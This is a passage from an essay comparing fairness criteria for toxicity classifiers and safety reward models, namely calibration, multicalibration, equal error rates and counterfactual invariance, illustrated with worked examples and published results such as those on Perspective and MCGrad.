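In a footnote, Hedden considers a case where the coins have no labels. We know only that every coin in room A has a 0.1 probability of landing heads and every coin in room B has a 0.3 probability, so the only calibrated method is to score people by their room. In that case, Hedden would rather drop the requirement that a fair predictor ignore group membership than drop calibration.

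In our running example, the same method scores every A comment at the group's base rate, 0.30, and every B comment at 0.10. These scores are perfectly calibrated within both groups, although they depend only on the group's name. A friendly greeting to A gets the same score as a threat against A. With the threshold of 0.2, a moderator would block all the comments about A, including 700 harmless ones, and publish all the comments about B, including 100 harmful ones. Used as a reward, the score would push a language model away from mentioning A. The early toxicity classifier that gave a high score to "I am a gay man" made a milder version of the same mistake.

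Hedden's defence of scoring by room doesn't carry over, because the room is all that anyone knows about those coins, whereas a comment has a text to read. The base-rate score ignores most of this evidence. Testing calibration within A and B doesn't reveal the problem, but measuring accuracy does. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, is 0.15 for the base-rate score. Giving every comment a 0.20 would do almost as well, at 0.16. Sharad Goel, in a talk announced in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, also holds that calibration is generally desirable but gives little guarantee of equitable decisions. Goel prefers to treat similarly risky people similarly, using the most accurate estimates of risk available. The argument from decision theory supports this too, since it was about the true probability of harm and not just any calibrated score.

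### Calibration on many overlapping groups

One reply to the base-rate problem is to require calibration on many more groups, including groups that have nothing to do with identity. This is called multicalibration. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, credit the idea to Hébert-Johnson and colleagues. The groups can overlap, so a comment may belong to "names A", "contains an insult" and "is about sport" all at once. For a scorer f and a group g, they define the calibration error as

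K(f, g) = Σᵥ P( f = v | g ) · ( v − E[ Y | f = v, g ] )².

To compute K(f, g), take the squared gap between each score v and the actual frequency of harm among items in group g that scorer f gives that score, weight it by how common the score is in the group, and add up the results. The scorer passes if K(f, g) ≤ α / μ(g) for every group, where α is a tolerance and μ(g) is the group's share of the data.

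Dividing by μ(g) makes the test looser for small groups. With α = 0.001, the typical error can be about 0.04 in a group that makes up half the data and about 0.32 in one that makes up 1 per cent. A developer who cares about a small minority would need a much smaller α, and enough labelled text about that minority to meet it.

The basic algorithm starts from an existing scorer and corrects it a piece at a time:

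1. Divide the texts into cells, each containing the texts in one group that have one particular score.
2. In each cell, find the gap between the score and the share of texts that are harmful.
3. Choose the cell with the largest squared gap multiplied by the cell's share of all texts.
4. Replace the score in that cell with the observed share.
5. Repeat until every group passes.

Each correction lowers the Brier score by the amount calculated in step 3, so the algorithm cannot go round in circles.

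As an example, we can apply the algorithm to the base-rate score with two more groups alongside A and B: comments that contain an insult and comments that don't. Suppose 500 of the A comments and 100 of the B comments contain an insult. In both A and B, suppose 55 per cent of the comments with an insult are harmful and 5 per cent of the others are. This gives 300 harmful comments about A and 100 about B, as before. With α = 0.001, the algorithm makes four corrections.

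| Comments corrected | Old score | New score | Fall in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 about A with an insult | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.0156 |
| 500 about A without one | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.0156 |
| 100 about B with an insult | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.0101 |
| 900 about B without one | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.0011 |

The final score depends only on whether the comment contains an insult. A harmless greeting now gets 0.05 whichever group it names.

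This worked so well because I chose numbers that made insults equally often harmful in both groups. If insults about A were harmful more often than insults about B, and the developer listed each as a group, a multicalibrated scorer would have to score them differently. So multicalibration stops a scorer from using identity as a proxy for other features that the groups capture, but lets it use any information that identity still adds. It also does not equalise error rates. At a threshold of 0.5, the corrected scorer flags 32 per cent of the harmless comments about A and 5 per cent of those about B, an example of the general conflict between calibration and equal error rates.

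### Multicalibration in practice

The basic algorithm needs a list of groups, and it slows down as the list grows. *MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version from Meta that needs only a list of features, such as age and country. It corrects an existing model using gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that adds up many small trees that each split the data on a few features. The trees also use the model's own score as a feature, so they can find regions such as "young users in one country with scores near 0.7" where the score is wrong. Correcting one region can make the score worse in another, so the procedure repeats using the corrected score. It stops when the error on held-out data stops falling, and it leaves the original model unchanged if the first round does not help.

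Hundreds of Meta's production models use MCGrad, which produces over a million predictions a second. In live tests on 27 models, it did significantly better on 24 than Platt scaling, a standard correction that fits a single curve to all the scores. In another comparison, across 120 models, it reduced overall calibration error for 86 per cent of them. This is good evidence that multicalibration can work at scale without making models less accurate, but not much evidence about fairness, because the figures cover each model's predictions as a whole and the models are binary classifiers in general, not safety scorers.

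Tax and colleagues measured errors within groups on 11 public datasets, on subjects such as income and credit. For groups that other researchers had defined in advance, a newer method, MCGrad, reduced a measure of the worst miscalibration in any group by 54 per cent on average. An older method that worked from the list of groups reduced it by 51 per cent. When the test covered a huge number of groups that nobody had specified, the reductions were 56 per cent for MCGrad and 12 per cent for the older method. A developer who already knows which identities matter may therefore gain little from MCGrad except speed.

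Fedorova and colleagues, in work published in October 2026, come closer to safety training. Their main experiments predict whether a language model's answers are correct, but they also tried predicting safety violations. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, judge responses from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset with human labels, and used its probability that a response was unsafe as the initial score. On 4,680 test examples, calibrating on the topic of the request reduced the Brier score from 0.166 to 0.107. Adding groups based on the model's written reasoning, such as whether it described a concrete way that the response could cause harm, reduced it further to 0.102. The calibration error in the worst topic fell from 0.552 to 0.068 with topics alone, but rose to 0.106 when the reasoning groups were added. That rise is small enough to be chance, but the average can improve while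 the result for one group gets worse.

None of these groups is an identity group, and Fedorova and colleagues deliberately keep the scores out of training. If a developer did use such scores as a reward, the calibration might not last, because it holds only for texts like those in the calibration data. When the researchers fitted topic corrections on one set of factual questions and applied them to another, the corrected scores were sometimes worse than the uncorrected ones (in one case, a Brier score of 0.468 instead of 0.382). Reward training changes what a policy writes, so its responses may come to differ from the texts used to calibrate the scorer.

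Hu (2024) points out in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that even a very long list of groups doesn't settle what a score means for one person. Hu imagines a risk tool that is calibrated by race and by age but not by sex. Emily, a white woman aged 20, gets 8 out of 10. Among people with that score, 80 per cent of white people and 80 per cent of 20-year-olds have the predicted outcome, but the figure is 67.5 per cent for women and 70 per cent for white women aged 20. Calibration alone cannot tell us which of these groups is the right one for Emily, a difficulty philosophers call the reference class problem. Adding groups helps, but only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every possible group, because for any other predictor we can define a group made up of its mistakes.

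This is a serious problem for the popular idea that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" for everyone. I think it is less of a problem for the argument from decision theory, because a moderator who corrects the scores for some groups will still make better decisions on average than one who corrects none, even if the scores remain wrong for other groups.

### Whether fairness requires calibration at all

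Lippert-Rasmussen (2024), in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, denies that it does. The argument starts from COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score an offender's risk of reoffending. Its maker defended it against a charge of racial bias by pointing out that its scores were calibrated for black and white offenders. In another version of the argument, *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen sets out three claims that cannot all be true:

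1. In hiring, a lack of calibration is not unfair bias.
2. Hiring and sentencing do not differ in this respect.
3. In sentencing, a lack of calibration is unfair bias.

An imaginary job market supports the first claim. There are 500 male and 500 female applicants, but because of past discrimination, 180 of the men and only 20 of the women are qualified. A committee judges the applications without regard to sex, and correctly classifies 90 per cent of the qualified applicants and 90 per cent of the unqualified ones. It approves 194 men, of whom 162 (84 per cent) are qualified, and 66 women, of whom 18 (27 per cent) are qualified. The committee's approval is much better evidence that a man is qualified than that a woman is, yet few people would say that the committee is biased against men. Lippert-Rasmussen defends the second claim by putting the burden of proof on those who think that hiring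 and sentencing differ. If both claims are true, the third is false. Lippert-Rasmussen is confident that we have to give up one of the three and, though less sure which, leans towards giving up the third.

The job market is not quite a counterexample to Hedden, because the committee gives verdicts instead of scores. Like the committee's approvals, the coin predictor's "heads" verdicts are more reliable in one room than in the other. But the verdicts are easy to turn into scores. A score that ignored sex would be 0.69 for every approved applicant (180 qualified out of 260), which is too low for the men and too high for the women. A calibrated score would be 0.84 for an approved man and 0.27 for a woman with the same application. That looks like a clear case of discrimination, and the base-rate score has the same problem. When the other evidence is weak, calibration forces a scorer to rely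 on identity. Better evidence reduces the problem. If the committee were right 99 per cent of the time, the two scores would be 0.98 and 0.80.

Lippert-Rasmussen allows that miscalibration can be a good sign of unfairness, as when people stereotype a minority as dangerous and its members reoffend less often than others with the same score. Harmless comments about gay people that get high harm scores look more like this case than like the job market. A reward model could also be held to a weaker condition than calibration, such as Spanning, which Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*. Every calibrated scorer satisfies Spanning, but unlike calibration, it is compatible with equal error rates outside trivial cases.

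Loi and Heitz argue that whether fairness requires calibration depends on how people use the scores. Ann and Bob need calibrated scores because they act on them for their own benefit. But suppose a judge deciding on parole sets different thresholds for each sex, so that men and women who would not reoffend have the same chance of staying in prison. The resulting "high risk" and "low risk" labels are not calibrated. If wrongful detention is the only harm that counts, however, neither sex is worse off, and Loi and Heitz conclude that the judge does not discriminate.

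A harm score in reward training partly resembles both cases. The training algorithm uses the score as given, as Bob does, so a miscalibrated score leads to the wrong balance between avoiding harm and being helpful. But when a language model learns to avoid harmless text about a group, members of that group are among those who lose out, and they never see the score. Like the prisoners, they have reason to care how often the scorer rates harmless text as harmful.

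## The case for equal error rates across groups

Calibration compares texts that have the same score. Error-rate parity instead compares harmless texts with harmless texts, and harmful ones with harmful ones. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, gave the standard definition of parity, which they call equalized odds. Once we know whether a text is harmful, its group must tell us nothing more about whether the scorer flags it. If F is 1 for a flagged text and 0 for any other, the condition is

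P( F = 1 | Y = y, G = A ) = P( F = 1 | Y = y, G = B ), for y = 0 and y = 1.

When y = 0, this means the false positive rates are equal across groups. When y = 1, it means the same share of harmful text is caught in each group, so the false negative rates are equal too. The scorer in our running example meets neither condition, with false positive rates of 20 and 5 per cent and false negative rates of 10 and 30 per cent.

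Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which applies only to those who qualify for the good outcome. For instance, people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one whatever their group. For a comment, the good outcome is staying up, and harmless comments qualify, so equal opportunity here requires only equal false positive rates.

A perfect scorer always satisfies equalized odds. In our example, it would violate demographic parity because it would flag 30 per cent of the comments about A and 10 per cent of those about B. But a useless scorer that flags everything, or nothing, also satisfies equalized odds, so the condition is only worth having alongside accuracy. Equalized odds rules out the base-rate score at the earlier threshold of 0.2, even though that score is perfectly calibrated.

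### Who bears the mistakes

If a website removes the comment "I am a gay man", it penalizes a writer who has harmed nobody. Every imperfect scorer makes such mistakes, and the argument for parity is that they should not fall more often on one group. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) makes the point about risk scores in general that the harmless members of the higher-scoring group have done nothing to warrant their higher scores. When the score is used to train a language model, the mistakes affect anyone who wants harmless text about the group, such as a gay teenager who asks for a love story and gets a refusal.

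Much of the disagreement with defenders of calibration is about which probability matters. A moderator who sees a flag wants to know how likely the comment is to be harmful. In our example, 34 per cent of the flagged comments about A are harmless (140 of 410), compared with 39 per cent of those about B (45 of 115), so to the moderator the scorer looks slightly harder on B. But someone who writes a harmless comment wants to know how likely the scorer is to flag it, and the scorer is four times as likely to flag a harmless comment about A as one about B.

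The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* groups arguments like this under the idea of equal care. Lazar and Stone, for example, hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve it without unreasonably burdening others. Grant points out that disadvantaged people often lack the features that predict good outcomes, so those who are low-risk have trouble showing it. A harmless comment about a frequently insulted group is similarly hard to identify as harmless if most of the training examples that mention the group are abusive.

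Missed harm matters for the same reason. The scorer in our example misses 30 per cent of the harmful comments about B, so people in that group get less protection from abuse. Requiring both error rates to match also prevents a developer from equalising only the false positives by raising the threshold for A, which would let through more abuse of A.

Babic and Johnson King treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as prima facie evidence that the developer does not care about the groups equally. In our example the ratio is 140 to 30 for A and 45 to 30 for B. Hellman agrees in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that such a difference is a reason for suspicion, but does not consider it unfair in itself, because the ratio also depends on the base rate. Suppose a scorer flags 10 per cent of harmless comments and misses 20 per cent of harmful ones in both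 groups. It makes 70 false positives and 60 false negatives for A, but 90 and 20 for B. Equal error rates can therefore produce very unequal ratios, so a developer has to choose which to equalize.

Hardt and colleagues also argue that equalized odds gives developers a reason to collect better data. If a scorer can't distinguish harmless from harmful text about A, a developer under no constraint can flag most of it, and the burden falls on people who write about A. Under equalized odds, the developer could flag that much harmless text about A only by flagging the same share of harmless text about B, so poor accuracy on A becomes a problem for the developer too.

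### Scores below the threshold

Two groups can have equal error rates at one threshold and still receive different scores below it. If every harmless comment about A scores 0.45 and every harmless comment about B scores 0.05, both false positive rates are zero at a threshold of 0.5. A moderator who uses that threshold treats these comments alike, but if a reward subtracts the score, harmless comments about A receive 0.40 less reward than harmless comments about B.

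One remedy is to apply equalized odds to the score itself. Hardt and colleagues require the whole distribution of scores to be the same for harmless texts about each group, and likewise for harmful texts. Parity then holds at every threshold. Kleinberg and colleagues use a weaker condition, "balance for the negative class", under which only the averages must match:

E[ S | Y = 0, G = A ] = E[ S | Y = 0, G = B ].

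One version of the criterion requires harmless texts about groups A and B to have the same average score, and likewise for harmful texts. For a safety reward model, the average score of harmless texts about a group is the average penalty on them, so this version suits training better than a count of flags does. However, groups with equal average scores can still have different error rates. If all the harmless comments about A score 0.2, while three quarters of those about B score 0 and the rest score 0.8, the averages are equal. But a threshold of 0.5 flags a quarter of the harmless comments about B and none about A.

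*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) presents several measures that need no threshold. Three of them use the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a random harmless text scores lower than a random harmful one. An AUC of 1 means perfect ordering and 0.5 means chance. The three measures differ in where the two texts come from. In their names, "positive" means harmful, "subgroup" means texts that mention the group, and "background" means all other texts.

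| Measure | Harmless texts | Harmful texts | What a low value suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Subgroup | Subgroup | The scorer confuses harmless and harmful text about the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Subgroup | Background | False positives for the group |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Background | Subgroup | False negatives for the group |

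Suppose two harmless comments about A score 0.3 and 0.6, and two harmful ones score 0.7 and 0.9. Two harmless background comments score 0.1 and 0.2, and two harmful ones score 0.5 and 0.8. The subgroup AUC is 1 because both harmless comments about A score below both harmful ones. The BNSP AUC is also 1. But the BPSN AUC is 0.75 because in one of its four pairs, a harmless comment about A (0.6) outscores a harmful background comment (0.5). Any threshold low enough to flag that harmful comment also flags the harmless one.

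These measures only register a shift large enough to put texts in the wrong order. In a simulation where Borkan and colleagues raised a group's scores slightly, all three stayed at 0.99 or above. They therefore added the average equality gap, which compares harmless texts with harmless texts. It is one half minus the probability that a background text outscores a subgroup text, so it runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and a positive value means that the group's texts tend to score higher. In the same simulation it was 0.42. (A second version does the same for harmful texts.)

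The team worked at Jigsaw, the Google unit that developed Perspective, a toxicity classifier many websites use. They compared Perspective's first version with a later one trained with the extra harmless examples that Dixon's team had proposed. They tested both on the 77,000 template sentences described earlier.

| Term | BPSN AUC, first version | BPSN AUC, later version | Gap among harmless texts, first version | Gap among harmless texts, later version |
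|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| queer | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| black | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

In the first version, a harmless sentence with "homosexual" was more likely than not to score higher than a toxic sentence about someone else. The later version mostly fixed this, but the gap among harmless sentences barely changed for "gay" and grew for "queer" and "black". The gap for "gay" is 0.47, which means that a harmless background sentence scores higher than a harmless sentence with "gay" only about 3 per cent of the time. A website that removes comments above a well-chosen threshold would see a large improvement with the later version. A developer who used it as a reward would still penalise harmless sentences about gay people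 more than most other harmless sentences, though the gap doesn't measure how much higher they score.

Borkan and colleagues also tested both versions on real comments that people had labeled by the identities they mentioned. On comments of fewer than 100 characters, the later version did better for most groups. The two versions differed much less across comments of all lengths, perhaps because Jigsaw's added examples were mostly short. Even on short comments, the later version did no better for Black and Asian people, groups for which Jigsaw had added no examples.

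Like any check on error rates, these measures need reliable labels, since a scorer that copies the annotators' bias will look fair.

### The problem of borderline texts

The multicalibrated scorer from the previous section uses only whether a comment contains an insult, yet it has a much higher false positive rate for A than for B. The average scores of harmless comments also differ, at 0.21 for A and 0.08 for B. The whole difference arises because insults are more common in the sample's comments about A.

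Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this the problem of infra-marginality. Whether a decision-maker holds two groups to the same standard depends on how it treats cases close to the threshold. An error rate averages over all cases, so it also reflects how many easy cases each group has. They imagine that police start arresting more black people for minor drug offences, and that courts release all these additional defendants before trial because they are unlikely to commit violence. The false positive rate for black defendants falls, since there are more harmless defendants and no more wrongful detentions, but nobody is better off. Likewise, adding 700 low-scoring greetings about A to our original sample would halve A's false positive rate, from 20 per cent to 10, without changing any scores.

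They also dispute the argument from incentives. Using data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, they deliberately made the predictions for black defendants less accurate by merging low-risk and high-risk people and giving them all their average score. This lowered the false positive rate because fewer people were above the threshold. The rate matched that of white defendants once the AUC had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than chance. A developer could therefore equalize false positive rates by discarding information. Equalized odds is harder to satisfy this way, because merging also leaves more dangerous defendants below the threshold, which raises the false negative rate.

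Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. For example, a teacher grades two sections of a course with the same rubric. Of the papers that get a B, 80 per cent deserve it and the rest deserve an A.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Papers given a B | 10 | 20 |
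| A papers wrongly given a B | 2 | 4 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in section 2 who deserved an A and got a B, complains that this mistake was four times as likely to happen to him as to a student in section 1. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because the teacher would have read his paper the same way there. Long argues that nobody can complain of unfairness between the groups if nobody has a reason to prefer the other group's treatment. Equalising the error rates would mean raising grades in section 2 or lowering them in section 1, and fairness doesn't seem to require either.

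Long's argument is convincing about Filbert, whose section has no influence on how the teacher reads the paper. But naming a group in a comment can change the comment's score. If "I am a gay man" gets a higher toxicity score than "I am a straight man", the writer of the first sentence has a reason to prefer the treatment given to the writer of the second. Long's premise therefore fails in the cases that made people worry about toxicity classifiers. It fails because the score changes when the identity changes, though, not because of the false positive rate itself. This reply supports treating unequal error rates as evidence of unfairness more than as a definition of it.

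Long accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence of miscalibration and can matter in other indirect ways. If a large share of a community's harmless members are in jail, each further wrongful detention may do more damage than the last, which would justify a higher threshold for detaining members of that group. Something similar could be true of chatbots if people stop asking about a subject after enough refusals.

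Better tests can also reduce the problem. The template sentences put every identity into the same contexts, so no group gets more borderline texts than another. With real comments, a developer can compare error rates among similar comments. In both groups, the multicalibrated scorer flags all the harmless comments that contain an insult and none of those that don't. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), on applying fairness measures to production systems, instead compares groups by their "prevalence at the threshold", the share of comments scoring near the threshold that are harmful. If half the comments about B that score close to 0.5 are harmful, but only a fifth of those about A, the system is holding A to a stricter standard. Easy cases don't affect this measure, but it checks calibration only at a single score, so it is little help when training uses the whole range.

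### Parity by treating a group worse

Suppose a better scorer wrongly flags 60 of the 700 harmless comments about A (8.6 per cent) and 20 of the 900 about B (2.2 per cent). The developer could make the rates almost equal by wrongly flagging 57 more comments about B, but this would not help anyone who writes about A.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that the usual methods naturally lead to levelling down, which means making the better-off group worse off to achieve equality. Equalized odds requires error rates to be equal but doesn't set their level. Developers normally look for the most accurate model that meets the condition, and the approach that loses the least accuracy is to change the decisions the model is least sure about in both groups. This somewhat helps the worse-off group and somewhat harms the better-off one. In a cancer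 screening system that misses more cases among black patients, it can mean deliberately missing more cases among white patients.

Hardt and colleagues propose correcting an existing classifier by changing some of its decisions at random, with probabilities that differ by group and are chosen to equalise error rates with the smallest expected loss. For the scorer in our running example, if both kinds of error count equally, this method would remove the flag from 18 per cent of the flagged comments about A and add one to 12 per cent of the unflagged comments about B.

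| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless comments about A flagged | 140 of 700 (20%) | 114 of 700 (16%) |
| Harmless comments about B flagged | 45 of 900 (5%) | 147 of 900 (16%) |
| Harmful comments about A missed | 30 of 300 (10%) | 79 of 300 (26%) |
| Harmful comments about B missed | 30 of 100 (30%) | 26 of 100 (26%) |

The rates now match, but total errors have risen by half. To spare 26 harmless comments about A, the method flags 102 more harmless comments about B and lets through 49 more harmful comments about A. It could do better if it used the scores instead of the flags alone, because scores carry more information. The randomness is also hard to defend to the people affected, since two identical comments can get different treatment. *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, by Small, Sokol and colleagues, examines this kind of conflict between parity for groups and treating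 similar individuals alike.

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on standard income and credit datasets. In each case they report, the toolkit narrowed the gap between groups partly by lowering performance for the better-off group. They also point out that researchers often publish only the size of the gap, which hides this drop in performance.

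Toxicity classifiers can show a related pattern. Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, trained one that wrongly flagged 4 per cent of comments mentioning an identity and 2 per cent of other comments. After they rebalanced the training data, the figures were 24 and 20 per cent. The ratio fell from 2 to 1.2, but far more harmless comments were flagged in both sets. (The figures seem to be shares of all comments, not of harmless ones, but most comments were harmless, so this makes little difference.) The retrained classifier missed fewer toxic comments. Half its new training data was toxic, compared with about 8 per cent of the original data, which probably made it more likely to flag any comment.

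Error rates are still worth measuring by group. Mittelstadt and colleagues think parity is useful for diagnosis, since unequal rates are a sign that a system may be harming groups in different ways. They object to using parity to choose which model to deploy. For that choice they propose minimum standards that every group must meet, which they call levelling up. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) discusses a related idea from political philosophy, maximin, which aims to make the worst-off group as well off as possible. A developer who follows maximin would not flag 57 more comments about B, because leaving them unflagged does not make A worse off.

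In that example, a developer might require that the scorer flag no more than 3 per cent of the harmless comments about any group. B already meets this standard, but the number of wrongly flagged comments about A has to fall from 60 to 21. Raising A's threshold would achieve this quickly but let through more abuse of A, so the developer also needs to limit the share of harmful comments missed. If no threshold meets both limits, the developer has to build a scorer that is better at judging text about A.

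## The case for scores that do not change when the identity is swapped

A scorer can meet fixed limits on both error rates for every group and still give "I am a gay man" a higher harm score than "I am a straight man". Counterfactual invariance rules this out because it requires a text's score to stay the same when only the identity is swapped.

### From people to texts

The idea started with predictions about people. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. Let A be the person's group, X their other observed features, and U the background causes that nobody observes. A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if

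P( Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a ) = P( Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a )

for every value y and every other group a′. Both sides concern the same person, who has features x and belongs to group a. The left side describes the predictions for that person as they are, and the right side describes the predictions had their group been a′. Changing the group may change some of the features too, because group membership can affect them.

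One of their examples is an insurer who wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one race prefer red cars as well, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. To put numbers on this, suppose a driver's taste for red cars is X = U + A, where U is aggressiveness and A is 1 for that race and 0 for everyone else. Checking the price for a driver with A = 1 and X = 3 takes three steps:

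1. Infer the background cause from what we know about the driver, which gives U = 3 − 1 = 2.
2. Set A to 0 and leave U alone.
3. Work out what follows. X would have been 2.

If the insurer sets prices by X alone, this driver would have paid less as a member of another race, so the price is unfair. Setting prices by X − A gives 2 whichever race the driver belongs to. The insurer has to know the driver's race to set a fair price, because ignoring race causes the unfairness.

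Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, brought the idea to text. They had a toxicity classifier that gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02. Their version, counterfactual token fairness, replaces the causal model with a list of identity words. For a text x, let Φ(x) be the set of copies made by exchanging one listed word for another. A classifier f passes if

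| f(x) − f(x′) | ≤ ε, for every text x and every copy x′ in Φ(x),

where ε is a small tolerance.

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) then extended the requirement to any property Z that should not affect a prediction. For instance, a classifier that judges whether a review is positive should not change its answer if "tasty Mexican food" becomes "tasty Indian food". If X(z) is the text that would have existed had Z been z, a predictor f is counterfactually invariant when f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′. The definition covers changes that no word swap could make, such as a change of dialect. But most of these alternative texts don't exist, so nobody can check the condition directly.

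### Why each text should pass

Filbert, the student in Long's example, had no grounds for complaint because the teacher would have graded his paper the same way in the other section. Counterfactual invariance gives every writer that assurance, which group averages cannot. If a scorer rates the harm in half the harmless comments about a group 0.2 too high and in the other half 0.2 too low, the group's average looks right, but the people who wrote the overrated comments still lose out.

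The swap test also requires no labels or base rates. The corrected scorer from our running example checks only whether a comment contains an insult, yet its false positive rate is much higher for A than for B. It passes the swap test because changing A to B doesn't affect whether the comment contains an insult. If an insult is equally serious for both groups, this seems like the right result, and the comparison of error rates is misleading.

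Some researchers doubt that the criterion avoids comparing groups. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that any algorithm that satisfies Kusner's definition also satisfies demographic parity, and that any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity can be trivially modified to satisfy Kusner's definition. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes this equivalence. The two criteria are not equivalent, at least for word swaps. A perfect scorer violates demographic parity in our example because the base rates differ, but it passes every swap test provided that no swap changes whether a comment is harmful.

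The most important consequence for a safety reward model is that identity can no longer count as evidence of harm. The base-rate score, which gives every A comment 0.30 and every B comment 0.10, fails every swap by 0.20. Identity can help predict harm when a text is ambiguous, so ignoring it can make scores less accurate. This is a fair argument for calibration if a moderator only wants to predict which comments are harmful. But a reward model's scores are also used to train a policy, which learns to write whatever earns more reward. If comments that name Muslims are more often abusive, then naming Muslims predicts abuse, but a policy can earn reward by dropping the Muslim character from a harmless story, which prevents no abuse.

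Invariance may also help when the texts being scored differ from the training data. Veitch and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether readers had found a product review helpful. In the training data, sentiment and helpfulness matched only 30 per cent of the time, so positive reviews were mostly unhelpful. In the test data, they matched 80 per cent of the time. An ordinary classifier did worse than guessing on the test reviews. Classifiers trained towards invariance to sentiment did much better, though they were somewhat less accurate on reviews like those in the training data. Reward training causes a change of this sort, because the policy's responses drift away from the texts the scorer was trained on. However, the theory behind the result covers only cases where the misleading association changes and the real causes stay the same, which a developer can't count on.

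A scorer that gives every text 0.5 is invariant, so invariance is useful only alongside accuracy. Invariance also doesn't guarantee equal error rates. Garg and colleagues describe a classifier that gives the same score to every swapped pair but is accurate only on the kinds of sentence in which people usually mention one group. It makes more errors on comments about another group, which appear in other kinds of sentence, and swapping the identities would not reveal this.

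### Training a scorer to ignore the swap

Garg and colleagues compared three methods. Blindness replaces every listed identity word with the same marker, so the classifier knows that a comment names a group but not which one. Augmentation adds swapped copies of the training comments and gives each copy the original's label. Counterfactual logit pairing penalises the difference between the two scores as part of the training loss:

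L = Σₓ J( f(x), y ) + λ Σₓ E | g(x) − g(x′) |

Here J is the ordinary loss for getting the label y wrong, and g(x) is the logit, which the classifier turns into a probability through f(x) = σ(g(x)). E is the average over swapped copies x′, though in practice training used one random copy per comment. The weight on the penalty is λ. With scores of 0.98 for "Some people are gay" and 0.02 for "Some people are straight", the logits are about 3.9 and −3.9. With λ = 1, the penalty for that pair is about 7.8, twice the ordinary loss of 3.9 for giving a harmless sentence a score of 0.98.

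They trained on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments with a list of 35 identity words, and held out other identity words to test whether the effect would extend to them. They used short comments from a different forum to measure the swap gap, which is the average difference between a comment's score and the scores of its swapped copies. The last two columns below are average differences between pairs of identity words.

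| Method | Swap gap, harmless comments | Swap gap, harmless comments, words kept back | Swap gap, toxic comments | Difference in false positive rates | Difference in false negative rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.241 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.000 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.155 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.165 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
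| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.010 | 0.039 | 0.104 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.004 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

Logit pairing nearly removed the gap for the listed words. Every method left the classifier about as good as before at ranking toxic comments above harmless ones (AUC 0.962 to 0.964). Augmentation did surprisingly little, and on artificial harmless sentences it widened the gap from 0.180 to 0.226. No method had much effect on the held-out words. The classifiers learned to treat only the listed words alike, so a developer has to list every group that matters.

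The strongest settings made false positive rates more equal across groups, but they made false negative rates less equal and caught fewer toxic comments. Garg and colleagues found that, among toxic comments with identity words, the λ = 5 version missed 83 that the original classifier had caught and caught 20 that the original had missed. One author judged that 27 of the 83 would have been less toxic with a different identity.

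A pairwise reward model needs slightly different augmentation because its training data consists of choices rather than labels. One way is to add random opening sentences to both answers, as Kumar's team did. Another is to pair a response with its identity-swapped copy under the same prompt and mark the pair as a tie. If d is the difference between the two rewards, the loss for a tie is −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d), which is smallest when d = 0.

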